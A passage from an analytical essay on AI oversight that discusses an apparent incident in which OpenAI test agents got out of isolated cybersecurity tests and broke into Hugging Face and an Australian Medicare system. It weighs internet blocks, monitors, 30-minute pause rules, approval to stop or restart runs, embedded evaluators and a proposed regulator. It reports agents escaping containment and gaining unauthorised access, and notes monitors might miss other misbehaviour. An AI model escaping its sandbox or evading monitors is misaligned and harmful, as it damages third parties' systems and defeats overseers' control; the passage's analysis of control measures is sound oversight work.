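| A duty to report incidents | Victims find out sooner | The victim, on its own systems |
| A regulator with penalties | Neglect becomes more expensive | Depends on the law |

The block on live internet access is the simplest of these and probably the most valuable for tasks like the Medicare question, because an agent that reads stored copies of web pages has no live site to break into. But OpenAI had also cut off its cybersecurity tests from the internet, and the agents still got out, so the block needs a second safeguard.

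OpenAI now requires monitors on all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It says that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitor knowing what the agents had done, and a different kind of misbehaviour might get past it. The earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the team's observation in late May shows that this is not automatic.

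Under OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Knight's technicians had no such instruction. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take 60 to 90 actions in those 30 minutes. The rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, and a mistaken pause only delays an experiment. It covers only the most severe alerts, so it depends on the monitor ranking them correctly. People can misjudge severity, as Australian officials did when they at first rated the Medicare breach as low impact. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would turn the rule into a limit set in advance.

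The company has also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it. Requiring approval only to restart a run does not weaken control, but Frimpong's Governance Inversion Hypothesis would become relevant if stopping a run also required several signatures.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave Parliament one sign that this works. According to Infobae, he said the company now watches its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and it is OpenAI's own account.

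Outsiders have so far investigated only after the event. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and published their findings on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI began to stop the tests. Evaluators embedded in a laboratory could watch the agents as they ran, and would not have to rely on the company's summary as Services Australia did. But an embedded evaluator who can only write a report may do no better than the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May, whose observation did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. An evaluator who could pause a run alone, and needed the company's agreement only to end the pause, would add real control but would also cause some needless delays.

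The pauses in training show that people can still stop even a company's most valuable work. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of the models it meant to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said these steps had brought "significant cost and delays". It also said in August that some research was slowly restarting under new controls, but by the end of September it had paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models, so its first set of changes had not been enough. It said it would resume this work only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

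A pause is the most complete form of intervention, but OpenAI decided when to begin these pauses and will decide how much confidence is enough to end them. It has a reason to be optimistic, since each week of delay costs it money and may help its rivals. The retailer would be in the same position if only the purchasing director, whose bonus depended on full shelves, could switch the agent off.

Australia's proposed regulator might change this. Albanese said it would oversee security controls during AI development and deployment, carry out its own evaluations and impose "significant penalties". Those powers alone would let it penalise a company for a dangerous test, but not stop the test while the agents were still running.
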